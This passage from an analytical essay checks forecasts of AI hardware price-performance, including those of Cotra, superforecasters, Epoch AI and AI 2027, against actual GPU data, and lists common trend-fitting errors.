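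Whether Cotra's rate held until 2025 depends on which chip the comparison starts from. The rate implies a fourfold gain in five years. In FP16 performance per dollar, ignoring inflation, the GB200 is 6.2 times as good as the V100 but only 2.6 times as good as the A100.

A 2022 forecasting tournament offers an unusual comparison between specialized and general forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the lowest price of computing on "a widely-used processor." In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar infers from the answers that superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) expected prices to halve every 4.1 years, which means computing per dollar would grow 18 percent a year. The tournament's question left out the gains specific to machine learning that Cotra had included, such as a factor of 2 from moving to 8-bit numbers.

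By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of computing per dollar was already above the superforecasters' 90 percent interval for 2024, and Cotra's revised figure was closer. But this is weak evidence about whether a separate forecast does better, because many participants had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. Some predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than what buyers could already get.

With the superforecasters' figures for hardware, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model implies a median date for transformative AI of about 2090 instead of 2050. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the delay, followed by hardware prices.

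Cotra's hardware forecast does not explain why her original date was too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which found her hardware and spending forecasts fairly close to Epoch AI's data. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year when it turned out to be closer to 200 percent.

### Epoch AI's limit and the AI 2027 forecast

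Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, also from 2022, projected when GPUs would stop improving. Its model, fitted to data on 1,948 GPUs, predicts speed from transistor size and the number of cores. Transistors stop shrinking at about 0.7 nanometers, and after that the number of cores can grow only until each core has the minimum number of transistors it needs. The model projected that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations per second, excluding Tensor Cores.

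It's too early to judge the predicted date, but AMD's MI325X passed the lower end of the range in 2024, at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in Epoch AI's data. FP32 speed is also now a poor measure of AI performance. From Nvidia's H200 to its Blackwell Ultra (the GPU in the GB300), FP32 speed rose 19 percent, while FP8 speed more than doubled.

The projection is hard to convert into price-performance. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of *Predicting GPU Performance*, the researchers wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. They did give a limit of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming three years of use. A single GPU at the projected performance limit would perform roughly that many operations in three years, so the conversion seems to have left out the GPU's price.

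The most recent of these forecasts comes from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) extended an Epoch AI trend of 35 percent annual growth in performance per area of silicon. It also projected that the total cost of owning computing power equal to one H100 would fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $15,000 in 2027.

The first step implies a gain of 1.6 times in a year. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent in 2025 bought 1.9 times as much as in 2024, or 1.7 times if the GB300 is counted at its FP8 speed. Dean was therefore close, though the GB200 was already on sale when he wrote, and his costs cover more than the chip.

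For Rubin, Dean projected 6,000 trillion FP16 operations per second, but Nvidia's figure is 4,000 trillion. He expected Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200. It is 1.6 times as fast in FP16 and 3.5 times as fast in FP8, so the forecast was too high for FP16 and too low for FP8.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged growth in computing power to be mostly on pace. That verdict combines chip quality with the number of chips, so it can't confirm the price-performance forecast.

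| Forecast | Period | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2020–25 | 32% | 21% from the A100, 44% from the V100 |
| Epoch AI, trend for all GPUs, 2022 | Early 2023 to late 2025 | 33% | 30–40% |
| Dean, 2025 | 2024–25 | 60% | 66–91% |

### Common failures and their signs

Most of the errors in this record leave a sign that a forecaster can check for before publishing:

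| Failure | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the number format in mid-series | Growth slows when the format stays fixed | The gain from 2024 to 2025 drops from 91 to 66 percent with the GB300 at its FP8 speed |
| Picking the best chip each year | A handful of chips sets the trend | An earlier FP16 estimate based on 9 record-setting chips had a doubling time of 1.8 years; Epoch AI found 2.3 years with 91 GPUs |
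| Starting or ending at a product launch | Removing one chip changes the result | Growth up to the H100 is 47 percent a year from the P100 but 25 percent from the V100 |
| Mixing sale prices with procurement costs | Price-performance jumps when the series switches sellers | Going from the H100's price to the TPU v6e's cost in late 2024 looks like a 6.3-fold gain |
| Counting one gain twice | The parts multiply to more than the measured total | Over the 18 years of the FP16 trend, the tenfold gain from Tensor Cores and FP16 is worth 14 percent a year. Adding it would raise the trend from 41 to about 60 percent, but the trend already includes it |
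| Starting from old data | The forecast for next year is worse than what buyers can get today | Tournament forecasts of computing prices for 2024 |

Picking the best chips can bias a trend in either direction. It raised the growth rate estimated from 9 chips, but lowered the one estimated from Epoch AI's series of monthly leaders. Forecasters therefore can't correct the bias by subtracting a standard amount, and should report the trend with and without the selection.

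### The case for each forecast

The best argument for a separate forecast is that accelerators kept improving after transistors stopped getting much cheaper. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* reports that transistor density at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago. Yet the price of a trillion FP16 operations per second fell by a factor of 19 between 2016 and 2024. Someone who had tied accelerators to the transistor trend in 2016 would have expected almost no progress.

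A defender of the common forecast can answer that much of this gain came from Tensor Cores, which Nvidia can introduce only once. From the V100 onward, price-performance grew 28 percent a year, not far above the 20 percent a year from Intel's cost per transistor. Tensor Cores also relied on denser transistors, which other chips also use.

The common forecast has the advantage of more data. General trends cover decades and many products, so one launch can't distort them the way the V100 distorted the accelerator trend. A forecast from accelerator data alone will also miss problems that start at the factories and memory suppliers all chips share.

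A forecaster who uses a general trend must first choose one, and the choice can change the forecast substantially. The general rates available in 2022 implied gains of 1.2 to 3.5 times by late 2025, while the GPU trends implied 1.9 to 2.5. For forecasts of about three years, this narrower range is a good reason to prefer a separate GPU trend, even though no test has shown that its errors are reliably smaller.

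Rubin will provide the next test, if forecasters first agree on a number format. Over two years from the GB200, the separate forecast of 37 percent a year implies a Rubin price of about $32,000 in FP16, and the common forecast of 20 percent implies $41,000. In FP8, the same rates imply $69,000 and $90,000. An actual price of $50,000 would be closer to the common forecast in FP16 but closer to the separate forecast in FP8.
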